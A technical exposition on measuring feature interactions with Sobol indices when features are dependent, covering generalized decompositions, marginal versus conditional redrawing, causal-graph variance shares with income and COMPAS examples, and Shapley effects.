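The formula counts dependence between features as interaction. For the sum of W1 and W2, it gives −ρ at any correlation ρ. It takes the variance removed by learning W2 after W1, subtracts the variance removed by learning W2 before W1, and divides by the total variance. At correlation 0.5, the total variance is 3. Learning W2 first removes 2.25, because W2 also provides information about W1, and learning it second removes 0.75. The difference is −1.5, or −0.5 of the total. At correlation −0.5, the total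 variance is 1. The two features tend to offset each other, so learning W2 first removes only 0.25, while learning it second removes 0.75. The difference is 0.5.

The double difference of W1 + W2 is 0 for any old and new values, so forms of the index that are equivalent for independent features no longer agree. A positive error is more dangerous than a negative one because an analyst would notice an index of −0.5 but could easily publish 0.5. Dependence can also hide a real interaction. For f = W1 + W2 + √6·W1·W2 at correlation 0.5, the variance is 10.5 and each average conditional variance is 5.25, so the formula gives exactly 0.

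In the running example, f = 2·W1 + W2 + W1·W2 + W1·W2·W3, suppose W1 and W2 have correlation 0.5 and W3 remains independent of both. The formula for W1 and W2 then gives −0.2 instead of 2/7.

### Grouping dependent features

The simplest fix is to treat each cluster of dependent features as a single feature. If the clusters are independent of one another, the Sobol decomposition applies to them unchanged. However, Broto, Bachoc and colleagues (2018) point out in *Sensitivity indices for independent groups of variables* that the resulting indices describe whole groups and cannot give the effect of a single feature. In the additive example, the only group is the pair itself, so its index is 1 regardless of how much each feature contributes.

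Grouping works better for interactions between features from different groups. The ordinary formula is still correct for any two such features, even when they are treated individually. Its value is never negative, and it is zero only if the two features do not interact. This holds because redrawing one feature given the rest of its own group does not change the distribution of the other group. Only pairs within a group need a different method.

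Independent groups also save computation when the model is a sum of one function per group. In a nuclear safety study with twelve inputs in two independent groups of six, Broto and colleagues needed 128 conditional variances instead of 4,096.

### Covariance shares

With dependent features, the parts of f can be correlated, so their variances no longer add up to Var(f). In 2010 Li and co-authors proposed crediting each part with its covariance with the whole prediction:

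share of S = Cov(fS, f) / Var(f)

These shares always add up to 1, because the parts add up to f. With independent features they equal the pure interaction indices.

The result depends on how one defines the parts. In *An approximation theoretic perspective of Sobol' indices with dependent variables*, Hart and Gremaud (2018) apply the usual construction from conditional expectations to f = W1 + W2. At correlation 0.5, the part for W1 is the average of f given W1, which is 1.5·W1 because a high W1 usually comes with a high W2. The part for W2 is likewise 1.5·W2. These add up to 1.5·(W1 + W2), so the part for the pair must be −0.5·(W1 + W2) to recover f. Its covariance share is −0.5, the same number as before. Hart and Gremaud conclude that one can no longer read the shares as contributions to the variance.

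### Generalized decompositions

A better choice of parts removes the false interaction. *Generalized Functional ANOVA Diagnostics for High-Dimensional Functions of Dependent Variables* (Hooker, 2007) builds on earlier work by Charles Stone to define a decomposition for dependent features. Each part must be uncorrelated with every function of only some of its features, a condition called hierarchical orthogonality. For example, the joint part for W1 and W2 must be uncorrelated with any function of W1 alone or of W2 alone, but the individual parts for W1 and W2 may be correlated with each other.

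| Construction | Part of W1 | Part of W2 | Part of the pair | Covariance shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional expectations | 1.5·W1 | 1.5·W2 | −0.5·(W1 + W2) | 0.75, 0.75, −0.5 |
| Hierarchical orthogonality | W1 | W2 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

An additive function already satisfies the condition, so it keeps its additive form whatever the correlation. In the running example with correlation 0.5, the parts that contain both W1 and W2 add up to (W1·W2 − 0.5)·(1 + W3). Their variance is 1.5 out of a total of 8.75, an interaction share of 17%, compared with −20% from the ordinary formula. The decomposition also includes a part for W3 alone, 0.5·W3, because W1 and W2 now agree more often than they disagree, so raising W3 raises the prediction on average.

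Single features can still have negative covariance shares. In f = 2·W1 + W2 with correlation −0.8, the share of W1 is 4/3 and that of W2 is −1/3, because W2 mostly cancels variation from W1. Each share splits into a structural contribution, the variance of the part itself, and a correlative contribution, its covariance with the other parts. For W1 in the additive example, these are 1/3 and 1/6. The structural contribution is the natural measure of interaction because it is never negative, but these contributions do not add up to 1. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, consider negative shares a conceptual flaw and prefer Shapley effects, which a later section covers.

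Iooss and Prieur also object to the theory's restrictions on the features. In *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011) proved that the decomposition exists and is unique if the joint density is everywhere at least some fixed fraction of what it would be if any group of features were independent of the rest. The ±1 features of the running example meet this condition with a fraction of one half. Normal features with any nonzero correlation do not, because the ratio of the two densities shrinks toward zero for extreme combinations of values, so the theorem does not cover even W1 + W2 when the features are normal and correlated.

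Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, replaced this condition with two milder ones. First, the features must not determine one another exactly, so a dataset cannot contain the same temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Second, the dependence must not come too close to that extreme. Specifically, a matrix of maximal correlations between groups of features, computed after removing what the groups have in common, must be positive definite. Two normally distributed features meet both conditions as long as their correlation is strictly between −1 and 1.

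The proof is geometric. A conditional expectation projects f orthogonally onto the functions of W1. The result contains everything correlated with W1, including the effect of W2, so it equals 1.5·W1. An oblique projection projects f onto the functions of W1 parallel to the other parts, which leaves out the effect of W2 and gives W1. The two projections agree for every part of every function only if the features are independent.

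The decomposition is unique only under hierarchical orthogonality. Il Idrissi and colleagues note that other conditions could lead to other decompositions, so the 17% in the running example depends partly on this convention. The convention is sensible because it assigns to smaller sets of features everything they can explain.

The other obstacle is computation, because the explicit formula for the parts fails when features depend on one another. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) calls the computation a difficult and open problem and describes TreeHFD, an algorithm that estimates the parts from a data sample using ensembles of decision trees. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) give explicit formulas for the generalized decomposition in *Generalized Functional ANOVA in Closed-Form*.

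### The total index as an approximation error

Hart and Gremaud reinterpret the ordinary total index of a set of features as the relative squared error of the best approximation to f that does not use those features. This interpretation holds whether or not the features are dependent, and the index always lies between 0 and 1.

In the additive example, the best approximation without W1 is 1.5·W2, with an error of 0.25. Freezing W1 at its mean of 0 is simpler, but it gives W2, with an error of 1/3. Hart and Gremaud recommend replacing a dropped feature with its expected value given the others. In this example, replacing W1 with 0.5·W2 gives the best approximation. They tested the method on a nonlinear function of ten features by replacing four that had little effect. The error fell as the correlations rose, and with many strong correlations it came close to the theoretical minimum.

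What they give up is the ability to combine indices. Their linear example has five correlated features:

f = 20·W1 + 16·W2 + 12·W3 + 10·W4 + 4·W5

At the strongest correlations Hart and Gremaud consider, the total indices of W1 and W2 are 0.0087 and 0.0196, but the total index of the pair is 0.4228. Removing either feature loses little accuracy because the remaining features can approximate its contribution, but removing both loses much more. An analyst who screened features one at a time would therefore discard W1 and W2, the two with the largest coefficients. Inclusion-exclusion gives an interaction of −0.39, although the model is purely linear. Hart and Gremaud acknowledge that the index is suited to simplifying a model and that it can hide the most important features from someone trying to find them.

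The same view gives a usable measure of interaction, which is the error of the closest function in which W1 and W2 do not interact. This error equals the total interaction index when features are independent, and it still makes sense when they are dependent. It is never negative, and it is 0 for W1 + W2. In the running example with correlation 0.5, it is again 17%, because the closest such function drops exactly the parts that contain both features.

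### Full and independent indices

Another approach replaces the features with independent variables. Keep W1 and write W2 as the part predictable from W1 plus a remainder:

W2 = 0.5·W1 + √0.75·V

Here V is standard normal and independent of W1, and the additive example becomes 1.5·W1 + √0.75·V. The two terms are independent, with variances 2.25 and 0.75, so the Sobol decomposition applies. W1 accounts for 0.75 of the total variance, including everything it shares with W2. V accounts for the other 0.25, which is what W2 contributes beyond W1.

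Mara and co-authors call these the full index of W1 and the independent index of W2. Reversing the order gives the full index of W2 and the independent index of W1. Both kinds have a first-order and a total version, so each feature has four indices. Iooss and Prieur point out that the full first-order index is the ordinary first-order index, and the independent total index is the ordinary total index. This explains how a feature's ordinary first-order index can exceed its ordinary total index, as 0.75 exceeds 0.25 here.

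The Rosenblatt transform can turn dependent features into independent ones even when they are not normal. It replaces each feature with its percentile among units that have the same values of the features before it in the order. This requires the conditional distribution of each feature, which the analyst may not know. Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque note in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) that the transform depends on the order. Ten features can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways. The usual procedure considers only as many orders as there are features, moving the first feature to the end to get each new order.

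The order of the features can create an interaction. For example, f = W1 + W2² with correlation 0.5 is additive and has variance 3. If W1 comes first, W2 is a combination of W1 and a remainder V, and squaring it produces a product of the two that accounts for 25% of the variance. If W2 comes first, f splits into a function of W2 plus a multiple of the remainder of W1, with no interaction. Full and independent indices help separate what a feature shares from what it adds, but they are therefore unreliable evidence that the original features interact.

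### Marginal and conditional redrawing

An analyst who measures interaction by querying the model must decide where the new feature values come from. Marginal redrawing takes a new W1 from the whole population, while conditional redrawing takes it only from units with the same values of the other features. In the additive example, half the average squared change in the prediction is 1 under marginal redrawing at any correlation ρ, but 1 − ρ² under conditional redrawing, or 0.75 when ρ = 0.5.

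Supporters of marginal redrawing want to describe the function itself. W1 has a coefficient of 1 whether or not it resembles W2, so its importance to the function should not depend on that resemblance. Conditioning on a near copy of a feature lowers the feature's index, so conditional redrawing can miss a feature entirely. If a lender's data contain the applicant's postcode twice and the model uses only the first copy, that copy's conditional index is 0 even if the model decides every loan by postcode. Marginal redrawing would show that the model relies on the first copy.

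With marginal redrawing, all the earlier interaction formulas hold again if the analyst draws every value independently, including the starting input. Il Idrissi and colleagues define pure interaction this way, using independent copies of the features with the same individual distributions. The pure interaction for W1 + W2 is 0. They measure dependence separately, by the variance of the difference between a feature's oblique and orthogonal projections. For W1 this difference is 0.5·W1, with variance 0.25. An analyst can then report interaction and dependence as separate numbers.

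The argument for conditional redrawing is that a model should be evaluated on possible inputs. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the example of a shuffled dataset that contains retired children. Predictions for such cases, as for any inputs missing from the training data, depend mostly on the model's built-in tendencies. Hooker had already warned in 2007 that common diagnostics can put too much weight on a function's behavior in regions of very low probability. Conditional redrawing keeps inputs within the data distribution, and its total index keeps the meaning that Hart and Gremaud gave it. However, combining these indices by inclusion-exclusion produces the −0.5 in the additive example.

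The double difference avoids that error but cannot avoid implausible inputs. It uses predictions at the four corners of a rectangle. If W1 and W2 are nearly equal in all the data, any large rectangle has at least one corner far from the data. The data then contain almost no information about how the two features interact, and no method of redrawing can supply it.

### Evidence on unrestricted permutation

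Borgonovo and colleagues tested how much implausible inputs matter in practice. They studied permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's column among the rows and records how much the model's error grows. They prove that if the model predicts perfectly, the increase in squared error equals twice the unnormalized total index. An unrestricted shuffle corresponds to marginal redrawing, and a suitably restricted one to conditional redrawing.

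The main restricted method converts each feature to a normal scale and predicts it from the other features. It then shuffles only the prediction errors and converts the result back to the original scale. The new rows follow the distribution of the original data if the dependence between the features has the same form as in a multivariate normal distribution. A second method uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that imitate their dependence.

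They applied these methods to data on 506 Boston neighborhoods, with house values averaging 22.5 thousand dollars and a variance of 84.3. The model was a linear regression with products of pairs of features, and it explained 92% of the variance in test data. The table gives the importance of two features:

| Feature | Unrestricted shuffle | Restricted shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Land zoned for large lots | about 220 | 0.72 |
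| Crime rate | about 95 | 0.65 |

An importance of 220 is more than twice the variance of the house values. With knockoffs, the importance of zoning was still 54, so not every restriction solves the problem. SHAP, which also combines feature values from different rows, gave the property tax rate a contribution of 448 for a house worth 8.8. The predictions used to calculate that contribution included one of −1,000 for the same house.

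The effect of implausible inputs depended strongly on the model. They affected a random forest much less, since its predictions cannot leave the range of its training outcomes. For a neural network, an unrestricted shuffle inflated the importance of access to highways to about four times the value from a restricted shuffle, but the methods broadly agreed on which features mattered most. The regression with explicit products gave the worst results, as its predictions can grow without limit at unusual combinations of values. This is a concern for measuring interactions because products are the simplest way for a model to represent them.

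A simulation by the same group shows why the dispute is partly about definitions. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, and W1 and W2 each had a coefficient of 1. When their correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, the correct value of their importance, defined by conditional redrawing, fell from 0.167 to 0.033. Their importance under unrestricted shuffling stayed near 0.167 for a linear model and a neural network. Borgonovo and colleagues treat this as an error, but someone asking about the function would consider it correct, since the coefficients had not changed. For a random forest, their importance under unrestricted shuffling rose above 0.167, which is wrong under either definition.

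Marginal redrawing therefore seems reasonable for a simulator that engineers trust over the whole range of its inputs. For a trained model, the analyst should first compare the distribution of predictions before and after redrawing, as Borgonovo and colleagues do. In the Boston regression, unrestricted shuffling gave this distribution a long tail of extreme values, and restricted shuffling removed most of it. If such a tail appears, a large marginal interaction may exist only at inputs that never occur. Neither kind of redrawing takes into account why the features depend on one another, and Gao and Zhao use causal graphs to include this information.

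## Tracing variance through a causal graph

Two features can be correlated because one causes the other or because something else causes both. Gao and Zhao propose a measure, counterfactual explainability, that takes this causal structure into account. They give the example of two videos on an online platform, one an unauthorized copy of the other. The videos are identical, so no statistic can distinguish them, but all the credit belongs to the creator of the original.

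### The hypothetical twin

The measure developed from the hypothetical twin described earlier, who has a person's environment but newly drawn genes. Y(G, E) denotes the height that a person with genes G and environment E would reach. This is a potential outcome, the value a variable would take if someone set its causes to chosen values. Researchers observe only one potential outcome per person, the one for their actual genes and environment.

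The twin's height is Y(G′, E), where G′ is the new draw of genes. If genes and environment are independent, the share of the variance due to genes is

share of G = Var(Y(G, E) − Y(G′, E)) / (2·Var(Y))

This total index also equals 1 minus the correlation between the person and the twin. Real twin studies use correlations too, commonly estimating heritability with Falconer's formula, which doubles the difference between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins. If heights correlate at 0.8 for identical twins and 0.5 for fraternal twins, the formula gives a heritability of 0.6.

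In practice genes and environment are not independent, because parents supply both. Lei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Heritability*, show that the answer then depends on which twin one imagines:

- A fraternal twin gets new genes from the same parents. If genes and environment do not interact, the share is exactly half of Falconer's figure, or 0.3 in the example.
- An unrelated twin gets new parents as well as new genes, so the share also includes genetic differences between families.
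- An adopted twin gets genes from an unrelated family but keeps the person's own parents.

The adopted twin is a case of marginal redrawing, and its share can exceed 1. In the sum W1 + W2 from the previous section, the two features mostly cancel at correlation −0.8, so the variance of the sum is only 0.4. Redrawing W1 from the whole population, without regard to W2, loses this cancellation and gives W1 a "share" of 1/0.4 = 2.5.

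Using a fraternal twin avoids this problem because the parents stay the same and only the random inheritance of their genes changes. Gao and Zhao's general definition extends this to any feature by keeping its direct causes fixed and redrawing only the remaining randomness.

### Replacing each feature with its noise

The definition requires a directed acyclic graph, which is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects and no path of arrows that leads back to where it started. The direct causes of a variable are called its parents. Each variable is a function of its parents and a noise term, which stands for everything else that influences it. The noise terms must be independent of one another, so the graph must include any common cause of two variables.

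Suppose W1 affects W2, and both affect Y:

W1 = E1

W2 = g(W1, E2)

Y = f(W1, W2, E3)

Substituting the first two equations into the third makes Y a function of E1, E2 and E3 alone. These are independent, so the Sobol decomposition applies to them. The share of W1 is the total index of E1, the share of W2 is the total index of E2, and their interaction is the total interaction index of E1 and E2. Any variance the features don't explain comes from E3, which is absent if Y is a black-box model's prediction.

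Redrawing E1 changes W1, which in turn changes W2. Redrawing E2 changes only the part of W2 that W1 does not determine. The table shows the effect on W1 + W2 when the features are standard normal with correlation 0.5. The last row assumes that X affects both features equally.

| Graph | Share of W1 | Share of W2 | Share of X | Interaction of W1 and W2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 causes W2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | | 0 |
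| W2 causes W1 | 1/4 | 3/4 | | 0 |
| X causes both | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 |

The first two rows contain the full and independent indices from the previous section. The graph now determines the feature order, which the analyst had to choose in that section. The false interaction of −0.5 no longer appears in any row.

If two features share an unmeasured cause, their noise terms are dependent and the method cannot separate them. Gao and Zhao suggest treating such features as one combined feature.

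### Three graphs for the same data

Let Y = W1·W2, where the data show two features that are +1 or −1 with equal chance and statistically independent. Gao and Zhao give three causal models that produce exactly these data:

| Graph | Equations for the features | Share of W1 | Share of W2 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrow between W1 and W2 | W1 = E1, W2 = E2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| W1 causes W2 | W1 = E1, W2 = W1·E2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
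| W2 causes W1 | W2 = E2, W1 = W2·E1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A hallway light has two switches and is on when they are in the same position. In the first row, the switches work separately, and flipping either one changes the light. In the second row, a hidden mechanism flips the second switch whenever someone flips the first. The two flips cancel, since Y = W1·W1·E2 = E2, so the first switch never affects the light. An observer who only records the switch positions cannot detect the mechanism, because E2 is a fair coin, which makes the two positions independent.

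The function f multiplies W1 and W2 in all three rows, yet the interaction share is 0 in two of them. A share of 0 therefore no longer means that f is additive, because the shares describe the whole system, including the process that generates the features. This matters because *Counterfactual explanability of black-box prediction models* (Gao and Zhao, 2025), an earlier version of the work, presents the method as a way to explain prediction models. Marginal redrawing is probably still better for showing what a model computes. The graph is needed to work out how a person's prediction would have changed if one of their features had been different from the start and everything downstream had changed accordingly.

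### Adding and removing features

Ordinary Sobol indices can also change with the choice of features. Suppose the features W1, W2 and W3 are each +1 or −1, any two are independent, and the product of all three is always 1. Each feature is then the product of the other two, so Y = W2 can also be written as Y = W1·W3. W1 has a share of 0 if an analyst describes Y with W1 and W2, but a share of 1 if the analyst uses W1 and W3. Both calculations are correct, and both use the same values of Y.

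W1's share of the variance in Y depends on the causal graph. If W1 and W3 together determine W2, and W2 determines Y, a change in W1 carries through to Y and W1's share is 1. If W1 and W2 instead determine W3, and Y depends only on W2, W1's share is 0.

Some shares stay the same when the graph becomes more detailed. A set of features is ancestral if it includes all the causes of its members that appear in the graph. Gao and Zhao prove that adding intermediate steps does not change the total share of an ancestral set, as long as the set is still ancestral and the new variables are not common causes of the old ones. They call this ancestral consistency. It holds because the response of Y to a cause is the same no matter how many intermediate steps the graph shows. The interactions within the set also stay the same.

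For example, suppose sex affects education and both affect income. Sex has no causes in the graph, so its share is the same whether or not the graph includes education. Education's share, however, can change. If the analyst inserts school quality between sex and education, some of education's noise is reclassified as school quality's noise, and the corresponding part of education's share goes to school quality.

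Ancestral consistency compares graphs that agree about all the potential outcomes. Agreement about the data is not enough, as the hallway light shows.

### Intrinsic causal contribution

In *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2024) also credit each variable only with its own noise, an idea they first published in 2020. If a train is late only because it waited for another late train, it has added no delay of its own, so its intrinsic contribution to later delays is zero. They interpret the noise terms through "structure-preserving interventions", which randomize a variable while imitating its usual dependence on its parents.

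The two methods differ in how they treat joint contributions. Janzing and co-authors measure how much learning a noise term reduces uncertainty about the target, and they allow measures of uncertainty other than variance. The reduction depends on which noise terms are already known, so they average over all orders of learning the terms using Shapley's rule, which the next section covers. Each variable gets a single number, with no separate number for interactions. With two unconnected switches, each switch would get 1/2 instead of 1. When one switch controls the other, the two methods agree.

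A drawback of the averaging is that a variable's number can change when the analyst adds an intermediate step that shares in a joint contribution. But the numbers add up to the total, which is convenient for a report with one figure per variable. In *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025) treat a neural network as a causal model, estimate intrinsic contributions in it and relate them to Sobol indices.

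### Two models with identical data

Even a correct graph and unlimited data may not determine the shares. Gao and Zhao show this with two models in which W1 affects W2 and Y equals W2. W1 and E2 are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In Model 1, W2 = W1 + W1·E2. In Model 2, W2 = W1 + E2.

| E2 | Model 1, Y if W1 = +1 | Model 1, Y if W1 = −1 | Model 2, Y if W1 = +1 | Model 2, Y if W1 = −1 |
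|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Under both models, Y is 2 for half of the units with W1 = +1 and 0 for the other half. Among units with W1 = −1, Y is 0 for half and −2 for the other half. The variance of Y is 2 in both models.

The models differ in how a change in W1 would affect a given unit. In Model 1, Y would change by 4 for half of the units and stay the same for the rest, so the average squared change would be 8. In Model 2, Y would change by 2 for every unit, giving an average squared change of 4. Redrawing W1 changes its value only half the time, which halves both averages. Dividing by 2·Var(Y) = 4 gives W1 a share of 1 in Model 1 and 1/2 in Model 2. The interaction of W1 and W2 is 1/2 in Model 1 and 0 in Model 2, even though Y depends directly on W2 alone.

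A randomized experiment would not help, because it too shows only one potential outcome for each unit. This problem does not arise in sensitivity analysis when the features are independent and the function f is known. But when one feature affects another, the analyst must know both f and how each unit's W2 would change if its W1 changed.

### Keeping each unit's rank

Gao and Zhao remove the ambiguity by assuming comonotonicity, which means that units keep their ranks on a variable when its causes change. For example, a woman who earns more than 70% of women with the same education and race would earn more than 70% of the corresponding men if she were a man. Model 2 satisfies the assumption, because raising W1 adds 2 to everyone's outcome. Model 1 violates it, because the units with the highest outcome under one value of W1 have the lowest under the other. Any model that adds noise to a function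 of the parents satisfies the assumption.

Under comonotonicity, a variable's noise is the unit's percentile on that variable among units with the same parent values. The data determine these percentiles and therefore every variance share. The calculation is equivalent to the Rosenblatt transform from the previous section.

The running example, f = 2·W1 + W2 + W1·W2 + W1·W2·W3, shows the effect of the graph under this assumption. Suppose W1 and W2 have correlation 0.5, as before, and W1 causes W2. Comonotonicity implies that W2 copies W1 in half of the units, is always +1 in a quarter and is always −1 in the remaining quarter. The interaction of W1 and W2 accounts for 14% of the variance. If W2 causes W1 instead, the share is 23%. The generalized decomposition, which uses no graph, gave 17%.

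Comonotonicity is a strong assumption that can rule out the true mechanism. In the hallway example, the position of the second switch is statistically independent of the first, so if ranks stay fixed, flipping the first switch does not change the second. All three graphs then give shares of (1, 1, 1). The contrast in the earlier table therefore depends on the hidden mechanism as well as the arrows, and an analyst who assumed comonotonicity would miss it.

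Without the assumption, the data only limit the shares to a range. Lei and colleagues prove that a feature's share reaches its lower limit when the potential outcomes of Y under different values of that feature are comonotone, given any covariates the analyst holds fixed. If the feature has only two values, reversing the ranks gives the upper limit. The exact upper limit for features with more values is an open problem, but a feature can never explain more than the variance that remains when the covariates are known, which gives a cruder limit. Gao and Zhao add that no general formula is known for the bounds on an interaction.

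The lower bound applies to the whole response of Y to a feature, including effects that pass through other features. Comonotonicity at each separate step does not guarantee the bound. For the switch with the hidden mechanism, the stepwise assumption gives a share of 1, but the true share is 0.

Zhang and Gao call the framework causal ANOVA. They avoid these difficulties by restricting their estimators to independent features and additive errors. These restrictions suit experiments such as the one on attitudes to immigration described in a later section.

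### Income in the United States

Gao and Zhao applied the method to the logarithm of annual income among native-born US adults aged 25 and over. They used survey data from 1994 and 2018 and split each year's respondents into eight age groups. In their graph, sex and race affect education, and all three affect income.

For each age group, they trained boosted trees to estimate 50 quantiles of education given sex and race, and 50 quantiles of income given sex, race, and education. Interpolating between the quantiles gave them an education level or income for any percentile. They then drew a random person, redrew the noise of one or more features, and recalculated everything downstream. They repeated this 1,000 times and calculated the interactions by inclusion-exclusion.

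Education had the largest share, between 5.4% and 15.7% depending on the age group and year. Sex ranged from 1.3% to a little over 9%, and race explained almost nothing. In most groups the three features together explained only 10% to 15% of the variance. Zhao gives detailed figures for three of the age groups:

| Age | Year | Education | Sex | Interaction of sex and education | Interaction as a fraction of the share of sex |
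|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–29 | 1994 | 5.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 41% |
| 25–29 | 2018 | 6.6% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 55% |
| 40–44 | 1994 | 8.9% | 6.2% | 2.1% | 33% |
| 40–44 | 2018 | 15.7% | 5.4% | 1.1% | 20% |
| 60 and over | 1994 | 12.3% | 9.5% | 3.0% | 31% |
| 60 and over | 2018 | 10.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 12% |

Gao and Zhao report that the interaction makes up about a third to a half of the total for sex. That fits the 1994 rows, but in 2018 the fraction was much lower in the two older groups.

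They take the interaction as a sign that education pays off differently for men and women, which would mean a different percentage gain, since income is on a log scale. But the interaction is between sex and the noise of education, so it would also appear if the gap in schooling between men and women were wider at some percentiles than at others, even if each year of schooling raised everyone's income by the same percentage.

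Sex accounted for a smaller share of the variance among younger people than among older people, and a smaller share in 2018 than in 1994, which Gao and Zhao attribute to a narrowing income gap. This is plausible, but a share can also fall because other differences in income have grown.

The estimates depend heavily on the statistical method. When Gao and Zhao assumed that the noise has the same distribution for everyone, the share attributed to education fell to as little as 20% of the original estimate. When they assumed normal noise with a variance that depends on the parent variables, the share attributed to sex rose to as much as three times the original, because a normal distribution misses the long tails of income and so understates the total variance. They prefer the quantile method because the data are skewed and their spread differs between groups. That is a good reason, but such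 large differences between methods suggest that the figures are rough.

Ancestral consistency offers a check on the estimates. For people aged 60 and over in 1994, the share of sex was 9.5% with all three features in the graph, 10.2% without education and 11.0% with sex alone. These shares are close, but they need not be identical because the comonotonicity assumption differs slightly between graphs. By the result of Lei and colleagues, the graph with sex alone should give the lowest share. It gave the highest, so the order must be due to estimation error. A Shapley value for sex, by contrast, changes by design when education is added to the graph, because half of the interaction then goes to education. Using the rounded figures in the table, this would lower the value from 9.5% to 8.0%.

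Gao and Zhao also computed bounds for 1994 without comonotonicity:

| Feature | Lower bounds across age groups | Upper bounds across age groups |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.3% to 1.7% | 86% to 97% |
| Sex | 3.0% to 9.6% | 95% to 98% |
| Education | 5.4% to 12.3% | 85% to 94% |

The upper bounds are not tight, so the true ranges may be narrower. Even so, the data alone do not come close to establishing that sex explains less than a tenth of the variance, a conclusion that depends on assuming comonotonicity.

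### Reoffending within two years

Xiong and Gao (2026), in *Technical Report*, used the same method on records of 7,214 defendants from the COMPAS dataset, which researchers often use to study bias in predictions of reoffending. The outcome was whether a defendant reoffended within two years. Their graph has arrows from age, race and sex to the number of prior offenses and the severity of the charge, and from all five to the outcome.

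Age had a share of 12.8%, race 5.0% and sex 3.4%. The interaction of race and age accounted for 2.3%, sex and age for 1.7%, and sex and race for 1.1%. Sex mattered most among defendants under 25, with a share of 10.3%, and race mattered most among those over 45, with a share of 10.0%. When Xiong and Gao replaced the boosted trees with linear quantile regression, the three features kept the same ranking, but the share of age fell to 3.4% and no interaction exceeded 0.03%.

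Xiong and Gao also removed prior offenses and charge severity from the graph, and age's share fell from 12.8% to 9.0%. They conclude that a meaningful part of age's role passes through those two variables. But age has no causes in the graph, so by ancestral consistency its total share should include every path to the outcome, whether or not the graph shows the intermediate steps. The drop more likely comes from comonotonicity, which imposes different restrictions on the two graphs, or from estimation error. Removing the steps should never raise the share of a feature without causes, yet race's share rose from 5.0% to 5.6%, so at least some of the change is error.

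## Shapley values computed from variance

When features interact, their first-order indices add up to less than 1 and their total indices add up to more than 1. To give each feature a single share of the variance, with the shares adding up to the full variance, we have to divide the variance from each interaction among the features involved. The usual way to do this is with Shapley values, which come from game theory.

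### From the Shapley value to the Shapley effect

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how a group of players should share what they earn together, given what every smaller group could earn by itself. Shapley's rule lets the players join one at a time in a random order and credits each with the rise in earnings when that player joins. The Shapley value is a player's average credit over all possible orders. It is the only rule that meets four conditions:

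- The values add up to the earnings of the full group.
- Two players who always add the same amount get the same value.
- A player who never adds anything gets zero.
- If the same players take part in two games, their values in the combined game are the sums of their values in each.

Owen (2014), in *Sobol' indices and Shapley values*, treated the features as players in a game where the value of a set of features is the variance it explains, which is its closed index. Song, Nelson and Staum (2016), in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, named a feature's resulting Shapley value its Shapley effect. It is the average share of variance removed by learning the feature when the features are learned in a random order.

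The running example, f = 2·W1 + W2 + W1·W2 + W1·W2·W3, has variance 7 and six possible orders:

| Order of learning | Removed by W1 | Removed by W2 | Removed by W3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1, W2, W3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| W1, W3, W2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| W2, W1, W3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| W2, W3, W1 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| W3, W1, W2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| W3, W2, W1 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 29/6 | 11/6 | 2/6 |

Dividing the averages by 7 gives Shapley effects of 29/42, 11/42 and 2/42, or 69%, 26% and 5%.

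With independent features there is a shortcut. The closed index of the features learned so far includes a part of the Sobol decomposition only once all the members of that part are among them. The variance of the part therefore goes to whichever member comes last. In a random order each member is equally likely to be last, so on average they share the variance equally:

Shapley effect of W1 = (sum of Var(fS) / |S| over all sets S that contain W1) / Var(f)

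For W1 the sum is 4 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 29/6, as in the table. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (Goda, 2020) credits this theorem to Owen. The theorem shows why a Shapley effect lies between the first-order index, which gives a feature's interactions weight 0, and the total index, which gives them weight 1.

*Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* (Plischke, Rabitti and Borgonovo, 2020) gives a tighter upper limit. With independent features, a Shapley effect is never above the midpoint of the feature's first-order and total indices, and it equals the midpoint only if the feature takes part in no interaction of more than two features. W1's Shapley effect is below its midpoint of 30/42 because of the three-way term. The same result gives a way to check for interactions beyond pairs without computing Shapley effects. The model has none if the first-order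 and total indices of all the features add up to exactly 2. In the running example they add up to 15/7, and the excess of 1/7 is the share of the three-way term.

A Shapley effect does not reveal what share of its value comes from interactions. If the features are +1 or −1 with equal chance, W1 + W2 and W1·W2 both give each feature a Shapley effect of 1/2, even though W1 + W2 has no interaction and all the variance of W1·W2 comes from interaction. Splitting interaction variance equally among the features involved can also make a feature look safer to drop than it is. W3 has a Shapley effect of 5%, but freezing it produces an error equal to 2/7 of the variance.

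This matters when someone audits a model one feature at a time. Ruess (2024), in *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects*, recalls a discrimination suit by Black women that failed because the employer had hired women, although those women were white. Ruess proposes limiting the variance share of sensitive sets of features, such as gender and ethnicity together, as well as that of each feature separately.

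### The Shapley-Owen index for pairs

Rabitti and Borgonovo, in *A Shapley–Owen Index for Interaction Quantification*, extended the Shapley effect from single features to interactions. For a pair, the index starts from the gain in explained variance that the two features produce together beyond their separate gains. If U is the set of features learned so far and v(U) is the variance they explain, this surplus is

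v(U, W1, W2) − v(U, W1) − v(U, W2) + v(U)

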